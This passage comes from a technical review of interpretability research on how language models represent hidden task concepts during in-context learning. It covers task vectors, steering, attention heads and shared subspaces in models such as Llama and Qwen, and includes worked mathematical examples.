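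The steering method was the same for these models. A blend halfway between the vectors for radius 1 and radius 4 has a target radius of 2.5. The radius the model actually used is the predicted point's distance from the origin. If that distance is 2.4, the squared error is 0.01 against the target, 1.96 against radius 1 and 2.56 against radius 4. On average, the error was lowest against the target, so the blends moved the output towards intermediate radii.

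The circle task is weaker evidence of a hidden concept than add-k, because any single point reveals the radius. A model can continue the circle by rotating the last point, without computing the radius. Averaging is also a bigger problem here, because the positions don't cancel out. Every trajectory starts in the same quarter of the circle, and the task vectors come from the middle of the sequence, after another quarter-turn on average. Even if the activations encoded only the current coordinates, the averages would lie in order of radius, and blending them would give intermediate radii.

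If the model encoded the coordinates, that would also explain why clockwise and counterclockwise trajectories form two separate curves, since they have reached opposite sides of the circle by mid-sequence. But a model that represented the radius and the direction of travel as two concepts could also produce two curves. Comparing individual activations from opposite points on the same circle would help decide between these explanations.

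Rectangles are harder because they have two hidden variables, width and height. The model can infer the width from a point on the right-hand edge but not the height, so it needs information from earlier points. Hong and colleagues trained a model on 32 combinations of side lengths and plotted the task vectors for 64 combinations. The vectors formed a smooth surface, and the first two components explained 91.97% of the variance.

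They report no steering for rectangles, which leaves open whether the model represents width and height separately. If it does, moving along the width direction should change the predicted width by the same amount at every height and leave the predicted height unchanged. A simple surface does not guarantee this. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) finds that steering one feature often affects many concepts, even in idealised settings, and concludes that showing that two features lie in separate spaces does not establish that each controls only one concept.

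### What a blend of two task vectors means

A blend of "add 1" and "add 10" could also represent uncertainty. In that case, a model given 20 and steered with two parts "add 1" and one part "add 10" should assign about two thirds of the probability to 21, about one third to 30, and little to 24.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found blends of this second kind. One of their small transformers read sequences of rolls from a biased die. The training data came from a fixed set of dice, and the model had to infer from the rolls which die it was seeing. They approximate the activation $h_t$ after $t$ rolls as

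$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues found that each weight approximates the probability of that die given the rolls so far, as in the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues.

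A model that arranges its task vectors on a line cannot distinguish an intermediate value from uncertainty between two values, because a mixture of two parts "add 1" and one part "add 10" is the same point as "add 4". This matters little in add-k, where a single example determines k. With dice, the model may remain uncertain for many rolls, so it needs a way to represent "either the first die or the second". The shape may therefore depend on how many examples it takes to identify the hidden variable, as well as on the variable itself.

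Yan and colleagues found that the model could often still predict well for dice outside the training set by using a subspace nearly at right angles to the task vectors. This subspace appeared only when the training data contained enough different tasks. A model that learns a line of task vectors from a few offsets may therefore not use that line for an unfamiliar offset. Their account of task vectors also failed on a task where the hidden variable was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, and where no short summary of the recent tokens could replace the whole history.

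### Three heads in Llama 3 8B

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied add-k, with offsets from 1 to 30, in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a pretrained model with 1,024 attention heads. With five examples, the model was right 87% of the time.

Like Todd and colleagues, they built function vectors, but they gave every head a coefficient and trained the coefficients so that the weighted sum of the heads' outputs would make the model add the right number. Training the coefficients together, rather than scoring heads one at a time by causal indirect effect, can find heads that are useful only in combination. The 33 heads with the largest coefficients produced a function vector that gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for the top 33 by causal indirect effect, although the two sets shared 13 heads.

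To narrow the set down, they mean-ablated some of the heads:

$$v_k = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_0} \bar{a} + \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{A}_0} \bar{a}^{\,k}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of 33 heads. The heads in $\mathcal{A}_0$ contribute their average over all offsets, $\bar{a}$, and the others contribute their output for offset k, $\bar{a}^{\,k}$. Keeping the information about k only in the 11 heads of layers 13 and 15 still gave 83%. These layers are near the middle of the model's 32, and Yan and colleagues also found task representations concentrated at middle depths in 12 pretrained models.

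Three of the 11 heads gave 79%, two gave 61% and the best one alone gave 21%. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the best head's output by 6, that head alone reached 85%. It therefore seems to carry most of the information about k, but too weakly to determine the answer without the other two.

Mean-ablating the three heads on ordinary five-example prompts reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. As a control, Hu and colleagues ablated 20 random trios drawn from the other 30 heads, and accuracy stayed at 86% or higher for 95% of these trios. This is a strict control because those heads had also scored well in the search. The three heads clearly matter, but 43% is far above chance among 30 offsets, so the model must have other ways to get the number.

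### Last digit and size

Each head's output has 128 dimensions. For the task vectors of each of the three heads, six directions explained 97% of the variance across the 30 offsets, and discarding everything outside those directions lowered accuracy only from 79% to 76%. Unlike in the small transformer, most of the coordinates did not simply rise with k. They rose and fell at regular intervals, and Hu and colleagues could rotate and stretch the six directions so that each followed a wave:

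$$c_T(k) \approx \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{T} + \varphi\right)$$

where $T$ is the period and $\varphi$ shifts the wave. The six waves have periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. With $\varphi$ set to 0 for simplicity, three of them give these values:

| Offset k | Period 2 | Period 10 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −1 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.64 |

The offsets 7 and 17 have the same last digit, so the waves with periods 2 and 10 have the same values at both, but the wave with period 50 has different values. The offsets 17 and 18 have similar values at period 50 because they are close in size, but their values on the shorter waves differ clearly. Four directions thus encode the last digit, and the two with periods 25 and 50 encode the approximate size.

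Hu and colleagues tested this division by editing the heads' outputs. When they kept only the four last-digit directions, the model usually got the last digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those four directions, errors in the last digit accounted for almost all the wrong answers. This is causal evidence that the heads represent the last digit separately from the rest of the number.

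The evidence for a separate odd–even signal is weaker, because removing the direction with period 2 made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the model can guess odd or even correctly half the time. Another likely reason is that the two directions with period 10 already determine the last digit, and therefore whether the number is odd or even.

### How the examples combine

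Hu and colleagues split each head's output at the end of the prompt into the contributions of the earlier tokens. Most of the signal in the six directions came from the answer in each example. In "5, 9", for instance, the head reads a signal for 4 at the 9. This was true even when a prompt's examples conflicted, with "5, 9" contributing a signal for 4 and "3, 10" contributing one for 7.

The head therefore does not appear to do the subtraction itself. The residual stream at the 9 already contains information about the difference when the head reads it, so earlier components must have combined the 5 with the 9. The three heads gather the results and carry them to the end of the prompt. It remains unknown where the model computes the concept, as with the layer 24 heads in Gemma 2 27B.

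Hu and colleagues also argue that later examples correct errors in earlier ones. For each of the five examples in a prompt, they measured how strongly the residual stream at the answer pointed towards the right offset. They then correlated these measurements between each pair of examples over 100 prompts. For the best head, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27, a net of −1.74.

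To see how large this is, suppose we scale the five signals $s_i$ so that each has a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is then

$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i\right) = 5 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between examples $i$ and $j$. Independent signals would give 5. A total correlation of −1.74 gives about 1.5, so the combined signal varies much less than it would if each example contributed independently.

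Any direct influence must run from earlier examples to later ones, because a token can't attend to later ones. The negative correlations don't establish that later examples correct errors, since later examples might also add less when earlier ones have already given a strong signal. A more direct test would weaken or distort the signal from one example and check whether the later signals change to compensate.

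### Other pretrained models

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, based its argument on Llama 3 8B. The October 2025 version adds three models, and its results are less uniform. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of function vectors built from the selected heads.

| Model | With examples | All selected heads | Best three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87% | 85% | 79% |
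| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 34% | 29% |

In the Llama models, a function vector built from about 30 heads was enough, and three of those heads did almost as well. In the two smaller Llama models, the function vector outperformed prompting with examples. Qwen 2.5 7B was the best of the four models at the task, but its function vector reached only 34%, using 210 heads. A weighted sum of all its heads reached 61%. The three-head account therefore describes the Llama models much better than Qwen.

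The shapes in Qwen also differ from those in the Llama models. Only one of Qwen's best three heads showed regular waves. The outputs of the other two changed abruptly between the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Hu and colleagues conjecture that tokenisation is responsible, because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while the Llama models encode every number below 100 as one token. The negative correlations between examples were strong in only one of Qwen's three heads.

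### The shape of a concept and the computation behind it

The waves may come from how Llama represents numbers in general, rather than from inferring a hidden offset. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents each number as a position on several circles. The number 17, for example, is at 1 on a circle of length 2, at 2 on a circle of length 5 and at 7 on a circle of length 10. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle separately.

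*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a concept's visible shape can be a poor guide to how a model computes with it. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, but to find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 in base 10 and converts the result to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP block. The model reuses these neurons for different kinds of sums.

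These prompts state the number to be added, so the model has to do the arithmetic but not infer k. The causal evidence is also limited, because steering along the circles changed the model's answer only when Goodfire made the signals many times larger than normal. Goodfire describes its account as incomplete for this reason.

Curved representations also make straight-line steering unreliable. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers a model from one day of the week to another. Moving the activation along a curve fitted to the days takes the output through them in order, whereas moving it in a straight line cuts across the inside of the curve and makes the output jump between days that are not neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a numerical concept, the mean of a distribution of numbers.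 Straight-line steering pushed the model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it.

The line in the small transformer and the waves in Llama 3 8B therefore lead to different predictions. Halfway between "add 1" and "add 11", the small transformer should add 6. In Llama, the two task vectors have almost the same coordinates in the four last-digit directions, because 1 and 11 end in the same digit. Any blend of the two would keep those coordinates, so the model should still add a number ending in 1, even as the size signal moves towards 6.

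## The view that concepts live in a shared subspace written by many heads

Hu and colleagues found that the offset in "add k" occupies about six directions in the output of each of three heads. But many heads can write to the same directions, so a concept can occupy a few directions without depending on only a few heads. On this view, researchers should look for a concept in directions of the residual stream and expect many components to write to them.

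### The same arrangement in many layers

Xu and colleagues looked for such directions mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using the reverse dictionary task. Each example pairs a description with the thing described, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and the model must name what the last description refers to. The descriptions come from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The model named 75% of the objects correctly with one example and 88% with 24.

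For each layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token for many objects and found the principal components that explained 95% of the variance. These directions changed quickly from layer to layer in the first half of the network, but much less from about layer 40 of 80.

To extract what the later layers have in common, Xu and colleagues used generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA). Let $X_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$, with one row per object. The method finds a single table of coordinates $G$, and a projection $W_\ell$ for each layer, that minimise

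$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G^{\top} G = I$$

The constraint in generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) rules out the trivial solution in which everything is zero. Suppose "raisin", "crepe" and "ukulele" have the coordinates 2, 1 and −3 along one direction in layer 40 and also along a different direction in layer 60. GCCA treats this as one shared dimension. "Shared subspace" therefore means that the objects keep the same arrangement across layers, although the directions that hold it can change with depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, they changed gradually.

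To decide how many dimensions to keep, the researchers shuffled the objects separately within each layer 500 times, which destroys any real correspondence between layers. They kept the dimensions whose agreement across layers was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. This gave 1,180 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions, across layers 38 to 79.

The subspace's 1,180 dimensions are a small part of the stream, but they are more than 60% of the maximum of 1,853 directions in which the centred activations for 1,854 objects can vary. The subspace is therefore closer to a general space for telling objects apart than to a compact code for one concept.

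### Restoring, removing and isolating the subspace

Xu and colleagues corrupted prompts in three ways, by putting mismatched text in place of the examples' descriptions, the examples' labels or the final description. They then patched only the part of the intact activation that lies in the subspace. With $p$ for the probability of the right word, they measured recovery as

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{intact}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

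With 24 examples, patching at around layer 40 recovered 91% of the loss from corrupted descriptions and 88% of the loss from corrupted labels. For a corrupted query, recovery peaked at 98% around layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78. Recovery is measured in log probabilities, which makes these figures look a little better than raw probabilities would. If corruption lowers the probability of "moon" from 0.8 to 0.01 and patching raises it to 0.6, the recovery is 93%.

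Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less, but they are again an easy comparison. On average they contain only 14% of the squared difference between two activations. The GCCA subspace presumably contains far more, because it consists of directions in which objects differ consistently. A stricter control would match the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions.

The number of dimensions also complicates the comparison between models. The subspace's advantage over random subspaces was smaller in smaller models, and in Qwen 2.5 3B the random subspaces often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models use more diffuse representations. But the subspace also takes up a larger share of a small model's residual stream, as the figures for five of their six models show.

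| Model | Layers analysed | Subspace dimensions | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38–79 | 1,180 of 8,192 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50–63 | 1,221 of 5,120 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16–31 | 1,250 of 4,096 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22–28 | 1,292 of 3,584 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32–36 | 1,537 of 2,048 | 75% |

In Qwen 2.5 3B, patching a random subspace of this size replaces three quarters of the residual stream, so it should work well wherever the concept is located. The weak result in Qwen may therefore be due to the control as much as to the model.

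Deleting everything outside the subspace in Llama 3.1 70B preserved nearly all of the model's performance, except in the final layers. Deleting the subspace itself lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, 44–45 and 77–78. A drop of 1 would turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.29. The damage is serious but partial, and Xu and colleagues infer that the model has some redundancy or other routes to the answer. Heads in later layers might also restore the missing information by reading the description again, since these interventions change the residual stream only at the last token.

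Removing the subspace reduced performance less when the prompt contained more examples, while isolating it preserved performance into deeper layers. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies on the subspace more robustly as examples accumulate. The isolation result supports this interpretation, but the smaller effect of removal suggests that information outside the subspace also became more useful.

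Xu and colleagues also tested whether different prompts arrange the objects alike. Suppose we subtract the activation for "raisin" from the activation for "moon" in a prompt with one set of examples, and keep the part of the difference in the subspace. We then rotate this difference to fit a prompt with other examples, and add it to the activation for "raisin" there. If the two prompts arrange the objects alike, the model should now favour "moon". They learned the rotation from a separate set of objects. At layer 44, the transfer raised the log-probability of the new word relative to the old one by 17 on average, close to the effect of a difference taken from the same prompt.

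These experiments are limited evidence about latent concepts. The prompt never names the object, but the object's name is also the answer, so a subspace that carried only the upcoming word could pass most of the same tests. Recovery does fall sharply at layer 79, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a transition from abstract processing to producing the word. They found similar patterns for antonyms, capitals of named countries, countries of landmarks and locations of national parks, but none of these tasks has an unnamed bridge entity that differs from the answer, such as Canada when the answer is Ottawa.

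### The heads that write to the subspace

To find the heads involved, Xu and colleagues patched each head's output separately under the same three corruptions. When they corrupted the examples, the heads with significant effects were mostly in layers 17 to 40, where the subspace forms. Of these, the heads before layer 38 attended mainly to the examples' descriptions, arrows and labels. When they corrupted the query, two later groups stood out. Heads in layers 33 to 42 probably process the query within the subspace, and heads in layers 79 and 80 may convert the result into a word. Xu and colleagues therefore describe two stages, in which the model first builds the subspace and then uses it.

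They also measured how much each head writes into the subspace. If $Y$ is the part of the activations in the subspace and $\Delta Y$ is what one head adds to it, the head's contribution strength is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \Delta Y \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

and its alignment is the cosine similarity between $\Delta Y$ and $Y$. In the early and middle layers, heads with significant effects scored higher than other heads on both measures.

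Because $\alpha$ uses squares, it understates each head's share of the signal when several heads write along the same direction. Suppose ten heads each write 1 unit along one direction, for a total signal of 10. Each has an $\alpha$ of 0.01, so the ten values add up to only 0.1, even though these heads supply the whole signal. A single head that wrote all 10 units would have an $\alpha$ of 1. Many heads can therefore build the subspace together while each one's contribution looks negligible.

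Individual heads tended to have lower contribution strengths in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B than in the smaller models. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models distribute the work over more heads. But larger models have more heads, so we would expect each to contribute less anyway. In the same two models, many of the same heads had significant effects under more than one type of corruption and scored highly on both measures, which looks more like a core group. MLP blocks can also write to the subspace, but this analysis does not measure their contribution. There is good evidence that heads across more than 20 layers help build the subspace, but it is unclear how evenly they contribute.

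### Why a few directions could be enough

The subspace could be much smaller if the model only had to distinguish tasks that differ in a few ways. Tang and colleagues work this out for linear regression. Each example has an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries and an output $y = w \cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ defines the task. They assume that tasks vary in only $r$ directions:

$$w = U\beta$$

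Here $U$ is a $d \times r$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\beta$ holds the $r$ numbers that identify the task. The output depends only on the concept coordinates, $z = U^{\top}x$. If $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 70$, a learner given $U$ would have to infer 70 numbers from the examples instead of 4,096.

A learner that doesn't know $U$ has to estimate all of $w$. Tang and colleagues assume that it uses ridge regression, a common stand-in for in-context learning in theoretical work. Given $M$ examples, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

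$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. They prove that the resulting prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = z^{\top}\hat{\beta} + \Delta(x)$$

The first part is the prediction ridge regression would make from the concept coordinates alone. The second, called leakage, comes from the irrelevant coordinates.

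An example with two coordinates shows how leakage arises. Suppose only the first coordinate matters, with $w = (2, 0)$, and the examples are (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with output 2. The average product of the two coordinates is 0.5 rather than 0, so ridge regression cannot fully separate their effects. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it fits the weights (1.2, 0.4). For the input (3, 2), it predicts 3 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.4, while the correct output is 6. Using the first coordinate alone, ridge regression would fit a weight of 4/3 and predict 4, so the leakage is 4.4 − 4 = 0.4.

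The prediction of 4 is too low because the penalty shrinks the weight. This error fades with more examples if the penalty shrinks accordingly. Leakage makes the prediction depend on the second coordinate, which is irrelevant. Changing that coordinate from 2 to 12 raises the prediction by 4, although the right answer is still 6. If the second example had been (1, −1), the average product would have been 0, with no leakage.

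Tang and colleagues then bound both errors for random inputs whose relevant and irrelevant coordinates are independent. Both shrink with more examples. The bound on the error in $\beta$ depends on $r$ but not $d$. The bound on leakage also depends on the total variance of the irrelevant coordinates, which usually grows with $d$, so a low-dimensional concept does not by itself protect a learner from irrelevant information.

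Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove how a transformer performs in-context learning. A pretrained model may do nothing like ridge regression when it completes a list of capitals. $U$ picks out directions in the input, whereas patching experiments concern directions in an activation many layers later. The theorem gives a reason to look for a small subspace there, but it does not imply that one exists.

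*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses attention itself, which brings it a little closer to a transformer. It studies regression tasks with a similar low-dimensional structure and derives conditions under which a single-layer linear attention model can handle any angle between two subspaces of tasks. Linear attention omits the step that normally converts attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so this model is also far simpler than Llama.

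### About 70 directions in Llama 3 8B

To test the idea in a pretrained model, Tang and colleagues used 34 relations, such as country to capital, from a dataset of facts, with 12 examples per prompt. They first patched the whole residual stream at the last token of the query. This had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14 of Llama 3 8B, but the effect rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30, near the end of the model's 32 layers, for the main experiments.

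They fitted the subspace by pairing each activation with the vector that the model's final matrix assigns to the first token of the right answer. With the activations in $H$ and the answer vectors in $Y$, they computed

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^{\top} Y$$

and kept the fewest activation directions that captured 98% of the association. This gave 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions, depending on the run. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same procedure at layer 27 gave 45 of 3,584. The table shows the models' accuracy after patching different parts of the activation.

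| Part patched | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Concept subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Everything else | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% |

With intact examples, accuracy was 66.0% in Llama and 57.0% in Qwen. The Llama subspace therefore restored 20.5 points of the 26-point gap (78.8%), while its complement restored none.

A subspace trained to produce larger effects can change the output more than the whole activation does, so the whole activation is a useful reference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation shifts the log-odds of an answer by 4, one part can shift them by 6 only if the rest shifts them by −2. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a direction trained on film reviews to produce larger effects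 moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tang and colleagues chose their subspace without optimising the effect of a patch, and it did not outperform the whole activation in either model. Their results therefore show no sign of this inflation, or of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

Tang and colleagues also swapped relations. They took a subject with two relations in the dataset, such as a country that has both a capital and an official language, and injected the activation from one relation's prompt into the other's. In Llama, replacing the whole activation made the answer follow the injected relation 76% of the time in one direction and 64% in the other, about the same as the model's normal accuracy on those relations.

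| Subspace swapped in Llama 3 8B | Answers that follow the injected relation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Fitted to these relations | 58.8% |
| Random | 2.3% |
| Fitted to an unrelated task | 3.3% |

These results show that the chosen directions are special, but not whether they carry the relation or the answer. When the subject is France in both prompts, the activation from the capital prompt may already contain "Paris" by layer 30. This is more likely because Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace using directions associated with the answer tokens. The average activations for 34 relations can span at most 34 dimensions, so a subspace of about 70 dimensions presumably also separates answers within a relation, such as Paris and Rome.

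Patching between prompts with different subjects would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose we patch the subspace from a prompt asking for the capital of Japan into one asking for the language of France. If the model answers "Paris", the subspace carried the relation, and if it answers "Tokyo", it carried the answer. Hong and colleagues' transfers between tasks in Gemma 2 27B similarly guard against the possibility that the patch carries a finished answer.

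Tang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a more abstract rule, in which examples show whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. In Llama 3 8B, patching a 92-dimensional subspace restored 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation and 1.0% for the subspace's complement. Swapping this subspace changed the output language about two thirds of the time, but these patches could also have carried the translated word.

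The complement also contains useful information, despite its 0% result. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how examples changed the activation, then added either the concept part or the complementary part of that change to a run without examples. With 12 examples, the concept part gave about 66% accuracy, the complement 58% and the full prompt 75%. If accuracy without examples was about 40%, as in the main experiment, the complement alone recovered roughly half of the gain. They therefore describe the subspace as the dominant carrier of the task, but not the only one.

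Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, offer weaker support from six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. They reduced the residual stream to 30 principal components and tested whether the answer token's coordinate on each one is a weighted sum of the query's and the separator's. For the three best-fitting components, the sum explained 65% to 99% of the variance, depending on the model and task, and almost none after they shuffled the answers. Disturbing the last token along those three components changed Pythia 12B's answer in every capitals prompt, while disturbing it along the three worst-fitting components changed the answer in 25% of them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 72% and 0% on capitals, but only 9% and 6% on matching products to companies. This test shows that the disturbed directions affect the output,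 but it doesn't establish that they carry the relation.

### Information spread over the prompt

The experiments on Llama and Qwen patched the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Even if the task occupies only a few directions there, it could be spread over many tokens earlier in the prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments in Qwen 3 models.

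One study used prompts of the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin". The researchers copied the residual stream at one token in a middle layer to the same token in a prompt without examples, then checked whether the model could do the task. For most of 14 simple tasks, this worked at the colon just before the answer and almost never at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break or the "A". Yet a linear probe could identify the task from any of these tokens with near-perfect accuracy once the prompt contained a full example. Accuracy stayed high for nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so the probe did not depend only on each task's words.

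Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but it usually takes a form that can trigger the task only when it is needed, which Li and colleagues call a just-in-time representation. The two forms overlap. In Gemma 3 27B, probes trained on the other tokens also identified the task at the final colon, with perfect accuracy for simple tasks and 75% to 81% for tasks such as reversing a list. Copying activations from the colon after "Q" to the final colon also partly restored some tasks.

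A single token was not enough, even at the final colon, for two of the 14 tasks, which were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. Gemma 3 improved at both tasks with more examples, but the activation at the colon recovered less than half of the model's 32-example accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into one vector.

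Prompts that combine tasks show a clearer division between tokens. In one task, the answer to "upper, Greece, artists" is "lower, Athens, artistes", which requires an antonym, a capital and a French translation. Copying the activation at the colon enabled only the first answer. Li and colleagues also copied the activation at the comma before a later answer to the matching comma in a prompt without examples. Gemma 3 27B then got the next answer right 41% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they copied the colon's activation to that comma. Even with the matching comma, the model was less accurate than on the same tasks alone. Li and colleagues think the model may divide the information about a later task between the colon and the comma.

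Information also collects at the answers in the examples. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that no single task vector worked for a categorisation task, but patching all the answer positions together improved performance. For a task that relied on factual knowledge, patching the answer positions worked best in earlier layers and patching a single task vector worked best in later ones. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that three heads in Llama 3 8B read the offset at the examples' answers and carry it to the end of the prompt. It also fits Wang and colleagues' additive account, in which each example supplies part of the function vector.

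*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. It adds that other researchers have obtained more effective task vectors by combining activations from several layers and several of the arrows between inputs and outputs. A single vector at the last token may therefore summarise only part of what the model uses.

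### A few heads or a shared subspace

Patching the residual stream cannot show how many heads wrote to it. Tang and colleagues would have obtained the same results whether one head or 500 had written the 73 directions. Their experiments support the view that the concept is localised in directions, but do not show whether it is also localised in heads.

Comparing the effects of removing heads and removing the direction they write to would show whether a few heads or many carry the signal. Suppose the signal for Canada measures 10 units in the stream and later layers need at least 6. If one pair of heads writes 8 of those units, removing the pair leaves 2 and the model fails. If 100 heads write 0.1 each, removing any 20 of them leaves 8 and the model still answers Ottawa. Removing the direction itself leaves 0 in both cases. Real heads may also compensate for one another, which would complicate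 the comparison. Xu and colleagues removed the subspace but did not ablate the heads that write to it. Hong and colleagues removed neither the heads nor the directions they found in Gemma 2 27B.

Several results are compatible with both views. Todd and colleagues triggered a task in GPT-J by adding the summed output of ten heads to the residual stream. Later layers receive only the sum. In Gemma 2 27B, the layer 24 pair seems to compete with other components that carry information about the original country, as we would expect if they all write to the same directions.

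Hu and colleagues' results for addition in Llama 3 8B Instruct are the best case for both kinds of localisation in one model, although the model still often added the right number without the three heads.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the function vector for addition was weak even with 210 heads, but Tang and colleagues closed 84% of the accuracy gap on factual relations with 45 directions. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks and methods differ. Together, they fit the idea that a concept occupies few directions but depends on many heads.

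## The view that models succeed by shortcuts without inferring the concept

The number of heads or directions that carry a concept matters only if the model computes and uses the concept. Sceptics doubt that models always do this, and argue that the usual evidence cannot show whether they do. A model can answer accurately by comparing the query with the examples, without inferring the concept, and a probe can read a variable that no later component uses. Activations can also form a map of a hidden structure as a by-product of a much simpler operation.

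### Forcing a transformer to infer the variable

Mittal and colleagues tested whether transformers generalise better when they cannot compare the query with the examples. In a standard transformer, the query can attend to every example, which makes it easy to compute a weighted average of their outputs:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x_*)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_i, x_*)}$$

Here $x_*$ is the query, and $K$ measures how similar the query is to example $i$. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and it generalises the averaging shortcut in the add-4 example.

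In the modified model, a transformer compresses the examples into one short vector, the bottleneck. A second network sees only this vector and the query, so the vector has to summarise the task. Mittal and colleagues trained both designs from scratch with matched numbers of parameters. In their simplest task, linear regression, the output is $z \cdot x$ and the latent variable is the weight vector $z$. Other tasks included nonlinear regression, classification, pattern puzzles from IQ tests, and real data on gene activity, where the latent variable is the set of genes that biologists had switched off.

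Both designs were accurate on inputs like those in training, and the standard one was usually slightly better. Mittal and colleagues made the test harder by drawing regression and classification queries from a distribution three times as wide, and by using new combinations of familiar parts for the puzzles and gene data. If shortcuts were preventing generalisation, the bottleneck model should have done better than the standard one here, but it didn't. Both designs got much worse at regression, the standard one slightly less so, and both did fairly well on the other tasks.

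In most tasks, the bottleneck model had nevertheless inferred the right variable, since a linear probe could read it accurately from the bottleneck. An extra training signal that rewarded the correct variable hardly improved performance. Replacing the second network with the true formula helped much more. In linear regression, this formula multiplies the query by the inferred weights. With the formula, the model generalised well on most tasks. Nonlinear regression was an exception, probably because its latent variable is too hard to infer.

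The bottleneck model appears to have used the variable. The examples can affect its answer only through the bottleneck, and when Mittal and colleagues edited the bottleneck to encode a different value, the answers changed accordingly. But the second network had learned a rule that holds only near the training inputs. For instance, a network trained on inputs between −1 and 1 might compute $2x$ almost perfectly there but return 3.5 instead of 6 when $x$ is 3.

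The same search for an editable variable failed in the standard transformer. We would expect this if the model relied on shortcuts, but the variable could also be spread over many layers and token positions, where it is harder to find. These models are also quite unlike pretrained language models, since they learn one family of tasks and every token can attend to every other.

### A map of a grid in Llama 3.1 8B

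Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) looked for a hidden structure in pretrained models. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then gave the model the sequence of words from a random walk on the grid, in which each step moved to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. The prompt did not include the grid, but only neighbours of the last word were valid continuations. As the walk grew longer, Llama 3.1 8B assigned more probability to these neighbours.

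Park and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 26 over each word's recent occurrences and plotted the 16 averages on their first two principal components. After a long walk, the plot looked like the grid. They measured the match by the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

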